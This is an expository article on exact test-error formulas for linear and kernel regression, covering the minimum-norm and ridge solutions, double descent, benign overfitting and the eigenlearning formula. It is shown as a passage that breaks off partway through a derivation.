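# Exact error curves for linear and kernel regression, and why they do not describe feature learning in neural networks

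## What does an exact error curve describe?

An exact error curve is a formula for a fitted model's error on new data, given the number of coefficients and training examples. Such formulas exist for linear regression and for kernel regression, which extends linear regression to curved functions. They hold for large problems and give the error itself, including constants, whereas much of learning theory gives only an upper bound. Interest in them grew quickly after 2018 because neural networks with far more adjustable weights than training examples were fitting their data perfectly and still predicting well. Standard statistical teaching did not explain this well. Linear regression turned out to behave similarly, and it is simple enough that its error can be calculated.

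### Regression, noise and excess risk

Regression begins with n examples, each of which pairs an input x (a list of d numbers) with a response y (a single number). The usual assumption about the responses is

y = f*(x) + ε,

where f* is an unknown function and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The statistician chooses a family of functions with p adjustable coefficients, fits the coefficients to the examples, and uses the result to predict y for new inputs. In plain linear regression there is one coefficient per input dimension, so p = d, and the prediction is b₁x₁ + … + b_px_p, or b·x for short.

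The training error is the average squared error over the n examples. The test error is the expected squared error on a new example from the same source. No model can predict ε, so the test error cannot fall below σ². Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, subtract this floor and call the remainder the excess risk. When the true function is linear, f*(x) = β·x, and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the excess risk is ‖b − β‖², the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones. Zero training error does not imply zero excess risk, because a model with zero training error has reproduced the noise in its examples along with the signal.

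### Ridge regression and the minimum-norm solution

Least squares means choosing the coefficients that minimise the training error. When p is below n, there is normally only one such choice. When p is above n, the model is overparameterised. Infinitely many choices then fit the data exactly, so the training error does not determine which one to use.

Ridge regression settles the matter with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises

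(1/n) Σ (y_i − b·x_i)² + ρ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients and ρ is the ridge penalty. (Some authors leave out the 1/n, which only rescales ρ.) For any positive ρ there is exactly one solution, b = (XᵀX + nρI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of the matrix X are the training inputs and y is now the list of responses. As ρ shrinks to zero in an overparameterised model, this solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares, which statisticians call the minimum-norm or ridgeless solution.

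Gradient descent repeatedly moves the coefficients b a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest. If it starts from zero, it also converges to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, although its objective contains no penalty. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. Each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xb), a weighted sum of the training inputs, so a path that starts at zero stays among such sums. With small enough steps, it converges to an exact fit b̂ of that kind. Any other exact fit makes the same predictions on the training inputs, so it equals b̂ + z for some nonzero z at right angles to all of them, and hence to b̂. By Pythagoras, its sum of squares is ‖b̂‖² + ‖z‖², which is larger than ‖b̂‖².

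*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example with one training point, whose input is (1, 2) and whose response is 1. Any coefficients (b₁, b₂) with b₁ + 2b₂ = 1 fit it exactly. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1/2) and (1/5, 2/5) are all exact fits, with sums of squares 1, 1/4 and 1/5. Ridge regression gives (1, 2)/(5 + ρ), which tends to (1/5, 2/5) as ρ goes to 0. Gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move along the direction (1, 2), which meets the line of exact fits at the same point.

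The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on its starting point. From (2, −1), which also predicts 0 on the training input, it ends at (2.2, −0.6). The solution also depends on the choice of coordinates. Zhao shows that if each coefficient is written as a square, b₁ = c₁² and b₂ = c₂², gradient descent on c₁ and c₂ from a tiny positive start approaches the non-negative exact fit with the smallest sum of coefficients, here (0, 1/2). The predictor is still linear in x, but it is no longer linear in the weights being trained. The minimum-norm result therefore applies to models that are linear in their trained weights, a condition that most neural networks do not meet.

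### Features and kernels

Linear regression can also fit curves, because the inputs can first pass through fixed functions. For example, we can build two features, x and x², from a single number x (so d = 1). The prediction b₁x + b₂x² is a curve in x but is linear in its two coefficients. Everything above therefore still applies, with φ(x) = (x, x²) in place of the raw input. The function φ is called the feature map.

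A kernel is the inner product of two such lists. Here it is

K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) = x·x′ + x²·x′²,

and it serves as a measure of similarity between inputs: K(1, 2) = 2 + 4 = 6, while K(1, −1) = −1 + 1 = 0. The ridge solution is a weighted sum of the training feature lists, so its prediction takes the form a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_nK(x, x_n), and finding the weights requires only the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, describe the method in these terms, as a feature map followed by a linear fit. Since the calculation runs on kernel values alone, the number of features can be infinite.

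The kernel also determines which functions can be fit with small coefficients. Suppose the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. With features x and x², the minimum-norm fit is 0.5x + 0.5x². Rescaling the second feature to 3x² leaves the same quadratics available but changes the minimum-norm fit to 0.1x + 0.9x², because a larger feature needs a smaller coefficient. At x = 2, the two fits predict 3 and 3.8.

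So far, the features have been fixed and training has changed only the coefficients. If we replace x² with |x|^c, training can adjust c as well as b₁ and b₂. Changing c from 2 to 3 changes the second feature and raises K(1, 2) from 6 to 10. The prediction is not linear in c, so neither the ridge formula nor the gradient descent argument applies to this model.

A neural network with one hidden layer presents the same choice on a larger scale. It computes

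a₁g(w₁·x) + … + a_Ng(w_N·x),

where each of N hidden neurons applies a nonlinear function g to a weighted sum of the inputs. If the inner weights w stay at their random starting values and training fits only the outer weights a, the network is a random features model, which is linear regression with p = N. If training also moves the inner weights, the features come to depend on the data, and this is feature learning. (There is an intermediate case: in some very wide networks all the weights train but each moves so little that the network behaves like a kernel method.) Hastie and colleagues are open about where their own results stand. The features in their models are observed, not learned, and they warn that learning them could significantly change how a model that fits its data exactly behaves.

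### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The expected excess risk is the sum of a bias and a variance. Both are defined by keeping the training inputs fixed and refitting the model many times, each time with fresh noise in the responses. The bias (sometimes called the squared bias) is the squared error of the average fit. The variance is the average squared distance between the individual fits and the average fit.

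Zhao's two-coefficient example shows both. Let the true coefficients be (1, 0), so that the response to the input (1, 2) is y = 1 + ε. The minimum-norm fit is (y/5, 2y/5). Its average is (1/5, 2/5), at a squared distance of 0.8 from the true coefficients, and the noise contributes a variance of σ²/5. The bias is entirely in the direction (2, −1), about which a single example at (1, 2) gives no information. Some authors, including Zhao in one chapter, instead average over whole training sets, inputs included. This doesn't change the expected total error, but it counts variation from the random choice of inputs as variance.

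The classical account of model size follows from these two terms. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has a large bias and a small variance. A polynomial of high degree has little bias but a large variance, because it bends to follow the noise. In this account, bias falls and variance rises as the model grows, so the test error follows a U-shaped curve and the statistician should choose a model size near the bottom. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a textbook's statement that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data" and describe this view as still widely accepted at the time.

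### Upper bounds and exact limits

Checking whether the error curve is really U-shaped requires knowing the error quite precisely, and an upper bound is often not enough. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the excess risk is below 10 for a model with 100 coefficients and below 20 for one with 200. Both guarantees can be correct whether the true error rises or falls between the two models.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed distinguish two traditions in the analysis of kernel regression. In the first, researchers fix the model, let the number of examples n grow, and establish how fast the error decays, for instance in proportion to 1/n or 1/√n. In the second, they let the dimension grow together with n and derive the value that the error approaches. These results are called sharp asymptotics, and exact error curves are graphs of them.

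For linear regression, the standard setting is the proportional limit, in which the number of examples n and the number of coefficients p both go to infinity while their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed. In this limit the coefficients remain partly unknown, and the excess risk converges to a value that depends on γ. A regression with 200 examples and 400 coefficients is therefore at the same point on the curve, γ = 2, as one with 20,000 examples and 40,000 coefficients, provided the noise and the overall size of the true coefficients are the same. If p stayed fixed while n grew, least squares would eventually recover the true coefficients and the excess risk would go to zero, so there would be no dependence on γ to plot.

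For ordinary least squares with γ below 1, the limit is σ²γ/(1 − γ), while the familiar approximation for small models is σ²γ. The approximation is too low by a factor of two even when the model has only half as many coefficients as examples.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for working in this limit. It yields constants as well as rates, so a statistician can compare two methods whose errors shrink at the same rate. Its predictions also agree very well with performance on practical data. The sharpest results mostly require inputs whose entries are independent and Gaussian. Many still hold when the entries are independent but not Gaussian, and some extend to correlated Gaussian inputs, but the survey describes more general structured data as largely unexplored.

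A formula without randomness can describe a fit to random data because averaging reduces random variation. For example, the mean of the squares of p independent standard normal numbers has expected value 1 and standard deviation √(2/p), which is 0.45 for p = 10 and 0.014 for p = 10,000. The excess risk of a large regression similarly combines contributions from many directions and examples, and their fluctuations largely cancel when none of them dominates.

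Misiakiewicz and Montanari present a theorem that bounds the fluctuations for ridge regression in the proportional setting. With probability at least 1 − n^(−10), the bias and variance each lie close to a non-random value, called a deterministic equivalent, with relative errors of at most n^(−0.49) for the bias and n^(−0.99) for the variance. At n = 10,000 those bounds would be about 1.1% and 0.01%, although the theorem applies only once n exceeds a constant that depends on the problem. One can compute the deterministic equivalents from n, the penalty, the noise variance, the covariance of the inputs and the true coefficients, without generating any data. *High-dimensional analysis of ridge regression for non-identically distributed data* (2024) derives deterministic equivalents for data whose variances differ from entry to entry, so the examples need not share one distribution.

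Misiakiewicz and Saeed tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, using kernel regression with no ridge penalty. They drew 50 random training sets at each of many sizes, up to 20,000 images, and report excellent agreement between the measured errors and the predicted curve. Without a penalty, however, the theorem of Hastie and colleagues does not cover a band around p = n, where the fit can be extremely sensitive to the particular sample.

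### The puzzle of double descent

The classical picture fails in the region around p = n, which contains the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model first becomes able to fit every training example exactly. The U-shaped curve implies that models past this threshold predict badly, and that larger ones predict worse. But by the late 2010s researchers had trained neural networks and kernel methods that fit very noisy data exactly and still made nearly optimal predictions on new data. As model size increased, test error could rise to a peak near the threshold and then fall again, sometimes below the bottom of the U. Why can a model that has memorised noise predict well, and why can adding more coefficients help?

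Belkin and colleagues named this shape double descent in a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In one demonstration, they fitted a random features model to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model's error peaked when it had exactly as many features as examples, and there it had no predictive ability. They also suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked the effect partly because classical statistics usually worked with a small, fixed set of features.

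*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a letter replying to that paper, traces the curve to 1989, when Vallet and co-authors found it in experiments with minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. In 1990 Opper and co-authors gave a first theoretical result, showing that in particular settings the minimum-norm solution improves as soon as the ratio of examples to coefficients moves away from 1 in either direction. In 2000 Duin published curves from real data that look much like the modern ones. The letter also reports that a linear support vector machine, a classifier that maximizes the gap between two classes, showed no peak in Duin's experiments, so the peak depends on the fitting method as well as the number of coefficients.

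Double descent used to be called peaking. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) distinguishes model-wise double descent, where the model grows and the number of examples stays fixed, from sample-wise double descent, where the number of examples grows and the model stays fixed. In the sample-wise case, more data can make predictions worse. For example, a minimum-norm regression with 1,000 coefficients can predict worse from 1,000 examples than from 500.

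This is consistent with the bias-variance decomposition, which is an identity and holds for every model. As Zhao points out, variance does not have to keep rising with model size. It can rise sharply near the threshold and then fall. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November, describes the peak and the second fall as rigorously understood in linear regression, random features models and kernel methods, but a complete theory for deep networks as still elusive.

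## What is the exact test error of linear regression with more parameters than data?

The formula is shortest for isotropic inputs, whose p entries are independent with mean zero and variance 1. In the proportional limit, with γ = p/n, the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution converges to

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1, and

‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1.

Hastie and colleagues prove this for any distribution of the entries with slightly more than four finite moments, so the inputs need not be Gaussian. Both expressions go to infinity as γ approaches 1. When γ < 1, all of the excess risk is variance. When γ > 1, the bias is ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) and the variance is σ²/(γ − 1).

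### Bias: the part of β outside the span of the data

When p exceeds n, the n training inputs span an n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional input space, and the minimum-norm solution always lies in this subspace. Without noise, the solution would equal the projection of β onto the subspace, because that projection makes the correct prediction on every training input. The bias is therefore the squared length of the part of β at right angles to all the training inputs.

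For Gaussian inputs the subspace has a uniformly random orientation, so on average it captures a share n/p of ‖β‖². The bias term in the formula is the remainder, ‖β‖²(1 − n/p). With 50 examples and 100 coefficients, the bias is half of ‖β‖². When p < n, the training inputs span the whole space and the bias is zero.

*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) averages over whole training sets, so its bias is ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ)² and its variance is correspondingly larger.

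### Variance: the Marchenko–Pastur law

The variance depends on the sample covariance matrix XᵀX/n. Its eigenvalues s₁, s₂, … measure how much the training inputs vary along each of its principal directions. The noise adds

(σ²/n) Σ 1/s_i

to the expected squared error of the coefficients, where the sum runs over the nonzero eigenvalues. A direction with s = 0.01 therefore contributes 100 times as much variance as a direction with s = 1.

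The true covariance of isotropic inputs is the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1. The sample eigenvalues scatter around 1, and they keep scattering however large n becomes, provided p grows with it. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a theorem from 1967, gives their limiting distribution. The nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², with a density proportional to

√((s₊ − s)(s − s₋))/s,

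where s₋ and s₊ are the two ends. The lower end is 0.086 at γ = 0.5, 0.0026 at γ = 0.9 and zero at γ = 1. It then rises again, to 0.17 at γ = 2. The peak in the error comes from these very small eigenvalues.

For γ below 1, the average of 1/s under this law is 1/(1 − γ). There are p eigenvalues, so the variance is (σ²/n) · p/(1 − γ) = σ²γ/(1 − γ). For γ above 1, we can exchange the roles of examples and coefficients, because XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. This replaces γ with 1/γ in the formula, so the variance is σ²/(γ − 1).

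Geometry also helps explain why the test error is so high near the threshold. Suppose p = 100 and n = 99. Each training input has a squared length of about 100, but the other 98 inputs span all but two of the dimensions, so the part of the input outside their span, v, has a squared length of only about 2. To fit the noise ε in this one example without disturbing the other 98 fits, the coefficients must move by ε·v/‖v‖², which has a squared length of ε²/‖v‖². With only 50 examples, v has a squared length of about 51, so the same noise moves the coefficients much less. Nakkiran gives a similar account, in which an input added just before the threshold adds a new direction, but most of its length lies in the span of the earlier inputs.

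### The curve in numbers

Suppose ‖β‖² = 5 and σ² = 1. The baseline is a model that always predicts zero, which has an excess risk of 5.

| γ = p/n | n if p = 100 | Bias | Variance | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 111 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 91 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
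| 2 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |

Past the threshold, the error without a penalty falls to a local minimum of 3.47 at γ ≈ 1.81 and then rises towards 5. Between γ = 0.83 and γ = 1.25, the fitted model is worse than always predicting zero.

The variance falls after the threshold because the minimum-norm solution can spread the fit over more coefficients. The expected sum of squares of the fitted coefficients is 14.5 at γ = 1.1 and 3.5 at γ = 2. The error eventually rises because the bias grows as n examples cover a smaller share of the space. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal (σ² ≥ ‖β‖²), there is no dip. The error past the threshold then falls towards ‖β‖² from above, so the fit never has lower error there than predicting zero.

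Reading the table from the bottom up shows how the error changes when p stays at 100 and the number of examples grows. The error is 3.47 with 55 examples and 9.5 with 90, and it doesn't fall back to 3.47 until there are about 129. Below the threshold, each new example lowers the bias by 0.05 but raises the variance by roughly 100/(100 − n)², which is 0.04 at n = 50 and 1 at n = 90. Nakkiran simulated the same effect with 1,000 coefficients and found that the average over 50 trials closely matched the formula. At p = 100, the limiting formula is slightly off near the peak. For Gaussian inputs the exact variance is σ²n/(p − n − 1), which is 10 at n = 90, while the limiting formula gives 9.

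In this model, the error is smallest when γ is close to zero, and every γ below about 0.78 gives a smaller error than the best γ past the threshold, so the second descent does not mean that more parameters help. It is also a problem to read the curve as a comparison of models. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, point out that if n stays fixed, changing γ changes the dimension of the data and hence the regression problem itself. For example, the response depends on 100 inputs at p = 100 and on 200 at p = 200. The isotropic formula explains the peak and the fall after it, but it includes no case in which a larger model of the same data has a smaller error.

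### Two cases in which more inputs help

Hastie and colleagues analyse two variants in which a larger model can win. In one of them, the response depends on many independent inputs but the model uses only p of them. Let m be the share of the signal ‖β‖² that belongs to the missing inputs. Since these are independent of the inputs the model does use, their contribution looks to the model like extra noise with variance m‖β‖². For γ above 1 the excess risk is

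m‖β‖² + (1 − m)‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + (σ² + m‖β‖²)/(γ − 1).

Adding inputs now lets the regression capture signal that no fit to the smaller set could. That signal had acted as noise, so capturing it also lowers the variance.

Whether this is enough depends on how quickly m falls. With ‖β‖² = 5, σ² = 1 and m = 1/(1 + γ)², the lowest error is 4.59 below the threshold, near γ = 0.2, and 4.09 above it, near γ = 2.8. The larger model has the lower error, but neither improves much on the error of 5 from predicting zero. If m falls much faster, as 1/(1 + γ)⁵, the most useful inputs come first and a small model is best again. The lowest error is then 2.22 below the threshold, near γ = 0.4, and 3.52 above it.

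The other variant, a latent space model, supports large models more strongly. Here the response depends on a few hidden quantities, say d = 20. Each of the p observed inputs is a weighted sum of the hidden quantities plus its own independent noise, so each added input is another noisy measurement of the same 20 quantities. In the version that Hastie and colleagues solve, the variance of each hidden quantity given all the inputs is d/(p + d), which is 0.048 for 400 inputs and 0.005 for 4,000. The error falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest as γ goes to infinity.

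The table of inner products between training inputs shows why the fit does not go wrong. When p is large,

XXᵀ ≈ (p/d)(ZZᵀ + dI),

where the rows of Z hold the hidden quantities for each example. The noise in two different examples averages out over the p inputs, but the noise in one example multiplied by itself does not, and this produces the term dI. Minimum-norm regression on thousands of inputs then makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression on the 20 hidden quantities, with a penalty of ρ = d/n. With 400 examples, that is a comfortable problem with 20 coefficients and a small penalty of 0.05. The model has many more coefficients than examples, but the problem it solves is low-dimensional.

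### The best ridge penalty removes the peak

Without an explicit penalty, as in the results so far, a direction with sample eigenvalue s contributes to the variance in proportion to 1/s. With a ridge penalty ρ, its contribution is proportional to s/(s + ρ)² instead. This factor never exceeds 1/(4ρ), so the tiny eigenvalues near γ = 1 no longer make the variance diverge. The penalty also adds some bias.

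For isotropic inputs, Hastie and colleagues show that the best penalty is ρ = σ²γ/‖β‖². In the worked case this is 0.2 at γ = 1, and it lowers the error from infinity to 1.79. The tuned error (last column of the table) rises smoothly with γ and has no peak. With p fixed, more data always lowers the error, as *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves for optimally tuned ridge regression on isotropic data. It also proves that when a model is fitted to a projection of the inputs, enlarging the projection never makes the tuned model worse. According to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), Patil and Du have since extended the result to correlated inputs and fixed coefficients.

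In practice ‖β‖² and σ² are unknown, but we can choose ρ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic inputs, this choice gives the same limiting error as the best penalty.

I would take the peak, then, as a consequence of fitting without a penalty, more than of having a particular number of coefficients.

 

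The missing-input example supports the same conclusion. With m = 1/(1 + γ)², the tuned error is lowest near γ = 1, at about 3.24, where the error without a penalty is highest. But in the latent space model, the tuned error falls steadily as inputs are added, so a large model still helps after tuning.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

For isotropic inputs the best penalty is always positive if there is any noise, but real data can behave differently. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of genes in the liver. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validated error was lowest at a clearly positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, five of the ten measurements had their lowest error at the smallest penalty tested, and for four others a penalty near zero was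 almost as good as the best.

Their explanation is that the many directions in which the inputs vary little already act as a penalty. They prove this in a simple case where q columns of random numbers with variance nρ/q are added to any regression. As q grows, the predictions of the minimum-norm fit converge to those of ridge regression with penalty ρ on the original inputs. The proof takes one line, because the random columns add a matrix to XXᵀ that converges to nρI, the same matrix that the ridge penalty adds.

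If the built-in penalty is too strong, a negative explicit penalty can cancel part of it. The ridge solution is b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nρI)⁻¹y. When p exceeds n, this formula still makes sense for negative ρ, as long as nρ stays above minus the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 examples with 1,000 inputs that were weakly correlated with one another and equally relevant to the response. The signal lay entirely in one high-variance direction. The other 999 directions, each with variance 1, acted like a penalty of nρ ≈ 1,000, and the best explicit value of nρ was −150.

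Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, work out when this happens. Raising the penalty always lowers the variance. Its effect on the bias at ρ = 0 depends on how the coefficients line up with the inputs:

- If the coefficients are larger in the directions where the inputs vary more, a penalty increases the bias. The best penalty is then negative when the noise is low enough, and becomes positive as the noise grows.
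- If the coefficients are larger in the low-variance directions, a penalty reduces the bias, and the best penalty is positive even without noise.

Below the threshold the best penalty is never negative.

Richards and colleagues give an explicit condition for when a small positive penalty raises the error in a case with γ = 2, where half of the directions are strong (variance λ₁) and half are weak (variance λ₂). If λ₁ = 9, λ₂ = 1 and the strong directions carry all of the true coefficients, a small penalty raises the error once ‖β‖²/σ² exceeds 32/9, or about 3.6. If the coefficients are spread evenly over both groups, a small penalty lowers the error at every finite noise level.

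Exact fitting is still not the best possible method. Richards and colleagues note that the best linear estimator, which uses information about how large the coefficients tend to be in each direction, does not fit the data exactly. Ordinary ridge regression penalises all directions equally, which shrinks the strong ones too much, and a penalty of zero is only the best of these uniform penalties. Wu and Xu find that a penalty weighted by direction achieves a lower error than any ordinary ridge penalty, including a negative one. A cruder correction can also work. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) repeated a different experiment by Kobak and colleagues and multiplied the minimum-norm solution by a constant greater than 1, which gave a slightly lower error than the best negative penalty. The same correction did not help on the rat data, and on another data set the negative penalty did at least as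 well.

Unequal variances can also give the error curve a shape other than double descent. In the model with strong and weak directions, Richards and colleagues find an additional peak past the interpolation threshold, where the number of examples equals the number of strong directions. For general covariances, the error formula involves an equation for an effective ridge, and the same equation applies to kernel regression.

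### Benign overfitting

With the built-in penalty, a model may be able to fit noisy data exactly and still predict almost as well as the true coefficients. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) calls this benign overfitting and determines which input covariances allow it.

Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the true covariance, which are the variances of the inputs along its principal directions. Set aside the k largest. Bartlett and colleagues describe the rest with two effective ranks:

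r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)/λ_{k+1}, and

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λ_i)²/(Σ_{i>k} λ_i²).

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. If a few directions dominate, both are much smaller. Now let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

to the expected excess risk, provided k* is small compared with n. This is both an upper and a lower bound. Overfitting is benign when three quantities go to zero as n grows: r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*}.

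Fitting the k* strong directions is like ordinary regression with k* coefficients, and it adds about σ²k*/n to the test error. The weak directions absorb the rest of the noise, and if there are far more of them than examples, the fit can spread the noise so thinly that it hardly affects the prediction for a new input. The condition on r₀/n requires the total variance to be small compared with n, because otherwise the built-in penalty will shrink the useful coefficients too much.

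A covariance with ten directions of variance 1 and n² directions of variance n^(−3/2) meets all three conditions. At n = 10,000 there are 100 million weak directions, each with a variance of one millionth, so their variances add up to 100. Then r₀/n is 110/10,000 = 0.011, k*/n is 10/10,000 = 0.001, and n/R_{k*} is 0.0001. All three shrink as n grows. At n = 10,000, the weak directions act as a ridge penalty of about 0.01, which shrinks the ten useful coefficients by about 1%.

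The covariance with λ_i = 1/i² fails because its eigenvalues decay too quickly. The eigenvalues after the k-th add up to about 1/k, and the next one is about 1/k², so r_k is only about k. It doesn't reach bn until k is proportional to n, so the noise adds error that doesn't vanish as n grows. Isotropic inputs fail for a different reason. When p is much larger than n, n/R₀ = n/p is small and the noise adds little error, but r₀/n = p/n is large and the signal is lost. This is why the error in the worked example tends to 5.

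For a fixed covariance with infinitely many directions, the conditions are very restrictive. Among eigenvalues that decay like a power of their index i with a logarithmic correction, Bartlett and colleagues find that only those of the form 1/(i·ln^β(i + 1)) with β above 1 qualify. These decay barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. The conditions are much easier to meet when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n, as in the example with ten strong directions.

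For the error from noise to vanish, p must grow faster than n. R_k can never exceed p, so if γ = p/n stays fixed, n/R_{k*} is at least 1/γ and noise always adds some error. An exact fit can still predict well in the proportional limit, but it cannot approach the accuracy of the true coefficients. The bounds also contain unspecified constants, so they show which covariances make overfitting harmless but do not give the exact error curve.

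The proof assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent components. Bartlett and colleagues say that the features of very wide neural networks do not satisfy this assumption, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) also shows that when an exact fit minimises a different norm, such as the sum of absolute coefficients, whether overfitting is benign can differ greatly between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

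## How is the test error of a kernel method predicted?

In isotropic linear regression, every direction of the input is alike, so γ, ‖β‖² and σ² determine the error. A kernel's features differ enormously in size, and there are often infinitely many, so the error depends on each feature's size and how much it contributes to the true function f*. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for the average test error in terms of these sizes and contributions, n, the noise variance and the ridge penalty.

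### Eigenvalues and coefficients

An eigenfunction φ of a kernel K satisfies

E[K(x, x′)φ(x′)] = λφ(x),

where the average runs over a random input x′ and the number λ is the eigenvalue. We can choose the eigenfunctions so that each has a mean square of 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. The kernel is then Σ λ_iφ_i(x)φ_i(x′). Kernel regression is therefore linear regression on the features √λ_i·φ_i(x), which do not overlap and whose mean squares are the eigenvalues.

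The eigenvalues depend on the data as well as the kernel. For the earlier kernel K(x, x′) = x·x′ + x²·x′², if x is a standard normal number, the eigenfunctions are multiples of x and x², and their eigenvalues are the averages of x² and x⁴, which are 1 and 3. If x is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the eigenvalues are 1/3 and 1/5, so x now has the larger eigenvalue.

The second list describes the target f*. If the kernel can represent f*, then f*(x) = Σ v_iφ_i(x), with coefficients v_i = E[f*(x)φ_i(x)]. The squares v_i² add up to the mean square of f*. A mode is an eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue.

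### The effective ridge

The calculation starts with one number, the effective ridge κ, which solves

n = Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + nρ/κ.

(Simon and colleagues leave the 1/n out of the ridge objective, so their penalty equals nρ here and the last term is simply the penalty over κ.) Each mode then has a learnability,

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ),

which lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of v_i that the fit recovers on average. Modes with eigenvalues far above κ are learned almost completely, modes far below κ hardly at all, and a mode with λ_i = κ is half learned.

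With unlimited data, ridge regression would recover the share λ_i/(λ_i + ρ). Having only n examples therefore changes the average fit in the same way as raising the penalty from ρ to κ. Multiplying the equation by κ/n shows where the increase comes from:

κ = ρ + (1/n) Σ λ_i(1 − L_i).

Each mode contributes its eigenvalue multiplied by the fraction of the mode that the fit does not learn. When ρ is zero, the sum of these contributions is the built-in penalty from the previous section, which was about 0.01 in the benign overfitting example with ten strong directions.

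### The two factors of the error

The test error, noise included, is

n/(n − ΣL_i²) × [Σ(1 − L_i)²v_i² + σ²].

The bracketed expression is the error of the average fit. A fully learned mode adds nothing to this error, while a mode with L_i = 0 adds all of v_i², exactly as if that part of the target were noise.

The factor in front accounts for the variation between training sets. Let E stand for the test error. Simon and colleagues find that the fitted coefficient of mode i varies around its average with variance L_i²E/n. The test error appears here because everything the fit misses, signal or noise, disturbs the coefficients in the same way. Adding these variances to the bracket gives

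E = [Σ(1 − L_i)²v_i² + σ²] + E·ΣL_i²/n,

and solving for E produces the formula. If the responses are pure noise with variance 1, the bracket equals 1 and the prefactor is the whole test error, so we can read it as the factor by which the model amplifies noise.

For isotropic inputs and no penalty, all p eigenvalues are 1 and the coefficients v_i are the entries of β. When γ is above 1, the equation n = p/(1 + κ) gives κ = γ − 1, so every L_i is 1/γ. Then ΣL_i² = n/γ, the prefactor is γ/(γ − 1), and the test error is

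γ/(γ − 1) × [(1 − 1/γ)²‖β‖² + σ²] = ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²γ/(γ − 1).

Subtracting σ² leaves ‖β‖²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1), the isotropic result of Hastie and colleagues. Below the threshold, as the penalty goes to zero, so does κ. Every L_i then becomes 1, and the excess risk is σ²γ/(1 − γ), which also matches the earlier result.

In the benign example, the ten strong directions have L_i ≈ 0.99 and contribute 9.8 to ΣL_i². The 100 million weak directions have L_i ≈ 0.0001 each and together contribute another 1. The prefactor is 10,000/(10,000 − 10.8), or about 1.0011, so the noise adds about 0.11% of σ² to the error. The two terms in the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, 0.001 and 0.0001, add up to the same figure.

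The prefactor diverges when ΣL_i² reaches n. Since each L_i is at most 1 and their sum is at most n, this requires that n modes are fully learned and the others are not learned at all, which happens when the eigenvalues drop sharply just after the n-th. In ordinary double descent, the eigenvalues drop to zero after the p-th, so the peak is at n = p. Richards and colleagues found an extra peak where n equals the number of strong directions, which occurs because the eigenvalues drop to a smaller positive value after those directions.

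### Where the equation for κ comes from

Let u_i be the list of values that φ_i takes at the n training inputs. The table of kernel values, with nρ added along its diagonal, is M = Σ λ_iu_iu_iᵀ + nρI. The fit recovers the share λ_iu_iᵀM⁻¹u_i of v_i, plus some interference from other modes that averages to zero. Separating mode i from the rest of the table turns this share into

λ_it_i/(1 + λ_it_i), with t_i = u_iᵀM₋ᵢ⁻¹u_i,

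where M₋ᵢ is the table without mode i.

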